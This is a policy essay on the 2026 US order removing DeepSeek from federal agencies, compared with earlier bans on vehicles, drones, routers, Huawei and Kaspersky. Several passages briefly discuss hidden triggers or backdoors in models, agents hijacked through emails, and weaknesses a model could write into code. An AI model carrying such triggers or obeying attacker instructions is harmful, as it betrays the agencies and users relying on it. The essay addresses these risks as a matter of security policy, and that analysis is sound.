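On 24 July 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. He issued the order under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, and his department (DHS) published it on 20 October. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the secretary will review the order every year and that it does not cover national security systems. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*,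 2026).

Agencies had 60 days from the signing to request an exception, so the deadline passed about four weeks before the public could read the order. According to a law firm's summary, The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), contractors with the relevant contract clauses must also make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek in their work for the government, and must report anything they find within three business days.

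Most of the department's reasons concern access to data. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), it cited DeepSeek's servers in China, the Chinese authorities' power over private companies, and the personal details DeepSeek collects when people open accounts. It said prompts from officials or contractors could give Beijing "actionable intelligence" on Americans or government programmes. The department added that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and cited research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. On the day of publication, an AFP report, Teleamazonas' *China critica la prohibición estadounidense de la IA DeepSeek en sus agencias* (2026), said there were no known security incidents caused by Chinese models.

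These reasons support a ban on DeepSeek's app much better than a ban on its weights. A contractor that runs a DeepSeek model on American servers sends nothing to DeepSeek, so the only security reason left for removing the model is possible malware. Flaws in the iPhone app are not evidence about the weights. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models. A broad rule is more practical, though, because officials often cannot tell who runs the model behind a product.

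The department advised agencies to monitor their network traffic, keep more detailed logs and control the movement of data until they had removed DeepSeek. Those steps are well suited to catching data as it leaves an agency's network, but they would not reveal a weakness that a model had written into the agency's code.

DHS gave reasons, but The National Law Review found none in the first order under the 2018 law, which the government issued in September 2025 against the Swiss software company Acronis AG.

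### Vehicles, drones, routers and high-risk suppliers

The US rule on connected vehicles, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, restricts a type of technology rather than named companies. It bars the import and sale of passenger cars whose communications hardware, or communications or self-driving software, comes from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The software ban begins with 2027 models and the hardware ban with 2030 models. Officials argued that a hostile government could use the connection to collect data or interfere with cars, but did not claim that one had done so. The rule excludes heavy vehicles, so it would not by itself stop an American city from buying a bus like Oslo's.

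In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put the Chinese drone maker DJI on its list of companies that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC stopped approving new types of drone for import or sale, according to Xinhua's *China opposes U.S. suppressing Chinese companies* (2025). People could keep flying the drones they already owned. Congress had given security agencies a year to assess DJI's equipment, and no assessment was public by the deadline. DJI may therefore have lost access to the market without anyone inspecting its drones for this purpose.

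The FCC has also banned imports of new models of Chinese-made home routers, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. In July 2026 the commission voted to bar devices that contain key hardware from Chinese companies on its risk list. Officials worry about routers mainly because hackers break into them, but an import ban solves only part of this problem. In 2024 the US Justice Department disrupted a network of hijacked routers that Chinese state hackers had used to hide their attacks. Most were old Cisco and Netgear models for which the two American companies no longer issued security updates.

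Britain's exclusion of Huawei from its 5G networks comes closest to a ban based on failed inspection. After the National Cyber Security Centre warned about assurance in July 2020, the government banned new purchases from the end of that year and gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks. It made the removal a legal requirement in 2022. Huawei had been in British networks for well over a decade by then.

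The European Union has so far mostly left decisions about excluding suppliers to its members. Its 2020 recommendations on 5G networks ask governments to consider how likely a non-EU state is to put pressure on a supplier, and to keep high-risk suppliers out of sensitive parts of the network. In 2023 the European Commission said that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other suppliers. In January 2026 it proposed binding rules that would let the EU exclude high-risk suppliers from critical sectors beyond telecommunications. The European Parliament and the member governments must approve those rules.

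Lithuania chose a narrower rule, which since May 2025 has prohibited remote access from China to the control systems of larger solar, wind and battery installations. Owners can keep their Chinese inverters if they block that access. This deals with the specific danger at much less cost than replacing the equipment, but it would not stop a command that the vendor had already built into the inverter.

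Several governments restricted DeepSeek before the US federal government did. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers in February 2025 because of its data collection. FDD (2025) lists bans or warnings on official use in Australia, Taiwan and the Netherlands, among others.

### A ban on a model with another name

Customs officers can stop a router at a port, but a model is a file that anyone can copy, change and rename. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China wrote in their November 2026 report that a downloaded model can end up in other products without disclosure of its origin, and that tracing these products is "far harder than locating a piece of equipment".

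The DeepSeek order is meant to deal with this by also covering "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This wording clearly covers a chatbot that runs on renamed DeepSeek weights. It is less clear whether it covers a new model trained on DeepSeek's answers, which would contain none of DeepSeek's weights. It could even cover an ordinary accounting program if its programmers had used DeepSeek to write some of the code. ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* describes the ban as covering any technology built with the aid of DeepSeek's models. Under that interpretation, a contractor would have to ask every software supplier which tools its programmers used, and many suppliers wouldn't know. Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that governments would have to make such requirements clear and "technically enforceable".

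An investigator with the model file can often establish where the model came from. An unchanged copy has the same hash as the original. Further training changes the hash but usually leaves most of the weights close to their old values, so the investigator can compare the two files directly. Configuration files revealed the origin of Rakuten AI 3.0. If a supplier offers its model only as a hosted service, the agency has no file to examine and must rely on what the supplier says.

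The order is therefore easiest to enforce through contracts. A supplier that makes a false statement to the government risks losing the contract and being prosecuted, so suppliers have a reason to keep good records. A ban on private use would not create that incentive, and it could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

### Proposals to exclude, test or leave open

The House committees want to exclude Chinese models from the most sensitive places because their developers are in China. They made 12 recommendations in November. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that these include banning Chinese-developed models from government systems and federal contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. None of these would stop Airbnb from using Qwen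 for customer service. A federal contractor's programmers would probably have to give up Cursor's Composer 2, which Anysphere built on a Chinese model.

According to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, Select Committee chair John Moolenaar argued when the investigation began that Chinese AI companies "are beholden to Chinese law" and could hand over Airbnb's data if officials asked. That argument fails for a model that Airbnb runs itself. A better argument, from the report's foreword, is that a company adopting a model also takes in its developers' priorities and choices. In a July letter released by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the chairmen asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in high-risk uses, and the November recommendations still focus on those uses.

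Booz Allen's recommendation to block Chinese models is also based on their origin, not on how each model performed in its test. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill from June 2025, would exclude AI made by companies tied to China and other foreign adversaries unless Congress and the White House budget office approved it, according to MeriTalk.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* makes the fullest case for testing before restricting. Its author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department and wrote a report on Chinese models for CNAS, thinks that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allies. The proposal has three stages:

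1. The US government tests Chinese models, with allies where possible, and publishes the results within days. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held back the results for months.
2. The standards agency that houses CAISI writes tests that any model can take, whether it is American or foreign. Cloud companies and large buyers adopt them voluntarily, and federal purchasing rules follow.
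3. The Commerce Department uses the results to decide which models, developers and uses to restrict.

The author estimates that regular testing would cost about $60 million a year, far less than the $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. The last stage could restrict private business more than the House committees' recommendations would, because the department could bar American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models for anyone. These companies currently give customers few assurances. Microsoft says in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, which include the Chinese open-weight ones.

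Others would apply the same rules to every supplier. Uren thinks organisations should plan for hard-to-detect risks in any AI system, wherever it was made. New contract terms from the US government's purchasing agency, which took effect on 19 October, forbid all contractors to train language models on government data or sell that data to third parties. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, sets security requirements for connected products from any country. A general duty to disclose remote functions would have covered both Deye's check on its inverters and Anthropic's hidden mark. But a vendor that had planted something on its government's secret orders would not disclose it, so such rules work best against carelessness and commercial secrecy.

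Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, so it gains from their spread whoever develops them. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which use the models, told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and Airbnb contrasted the "full flexibility" of open-weight models with the limits of proprietary ones. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, which lobbies for software companies, says open-weight models lower AI costs and bring other benefits across many industries. These are good arguments for open-weight models in general, but they don't settle whether a defence contractor should use a Chinese one.

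Beijing treats the American measures as trade discrimination. The Commerce Ministry told Washington to revoke its "discriminatory restrictive measures" and use the two countries' AI dialogue instead, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). The Foreign Ministry objected to "the overstretching of the concept of national security", according to CNA's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. The telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua predicted in Global Times' *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* that American agencies would pay more for AI and that the models would keep spreading because anyone can run them independently.

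The complaint about weak evidence is partly fair, since DHS pointed to possible malware without showing any. But China's internet regulator did the same in May 2023, when it barred critical infrastructure operators from buying products from Micron, an American memory chip maker, over security problems it did not describe.

### What the disagreement turns on

The House committees and Just Security differ mainly over how much testing can show. Tests are much better at finding reasons to reject a model than at clearing one. CAISI's hijacking results, for instance, are a strong reason not to let an agent built on DeepSeek-R1-0528 read strangers' emails, but no scanner can yet show that a frontier model has no trigger. Just Security is therefore too optimistic when it lists the presence of backdoors among the things testers can measure. A certificate should cover only what the tests can measure,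 such as how often a model obeys an attacker's instructions.

Supporters of exclusion can reasonably argue that power stations should not use a model that inspection cannot clear. That rule applies equally to American models, whose weights are just as hard to interpret and often unavailable. Excluding only Chinese models therefore requires a separate reason to trust Chinese developers less.

Supporters of limits on Chinese AI products base their case on Chinese law and the Party's power over companies. The clearest precedent for treating legal exposure as sufficient grounds for a ban is the American action against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. In June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited sales of its software because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services and the software had deep access to customers' computers. The decision did not depend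 on how well the product worked. Because antivirus software updates itself constantly, an order from Moscow could have taken effect on customers' computers within hours.

The Kaspersky argument applies readily to DeepSeek's app and to buses that accept remote updates, because the vendor can still act after the sale. It is weaker for a downloaded model, which the vendor can no longer change. Legal exposure is still a sensible reason to keep such a model away from weapons software, where one planted flaw could do serious harm and an alternative is usually available, but not to stop a company from using it to sort customer complaints.

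The time and expense of replacing a product affect how long a government can wait for evidence about it. The committees cite Huawei to argue that delay makes removal slower and more expensive. The comparison is less convincing for AI models, because the committees themselves say that replacing a model can take months, while removing network equipment took years. Replacing a city's Chinese buses only as they wore out would take much longer than replacing a model, so the case for deciding before purchase whether to exclude a product is stronger for vehicles.

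American models can also cost more to run, up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through a programming interface, according to the committees. Many price gaps are smaller, and the committees did not estimate the cost for companies that run models on their own machines.

Exclusion would cost less if there were a cheap American alternative. Mint reports that the committees propose a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared facilities for evaluating models and lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren called their proposal for a domestic alternative great. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that by early September Congress was advancing a separate bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Customers would also have to trust the developers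 of the American models, unless those developers published their training data and methods too.
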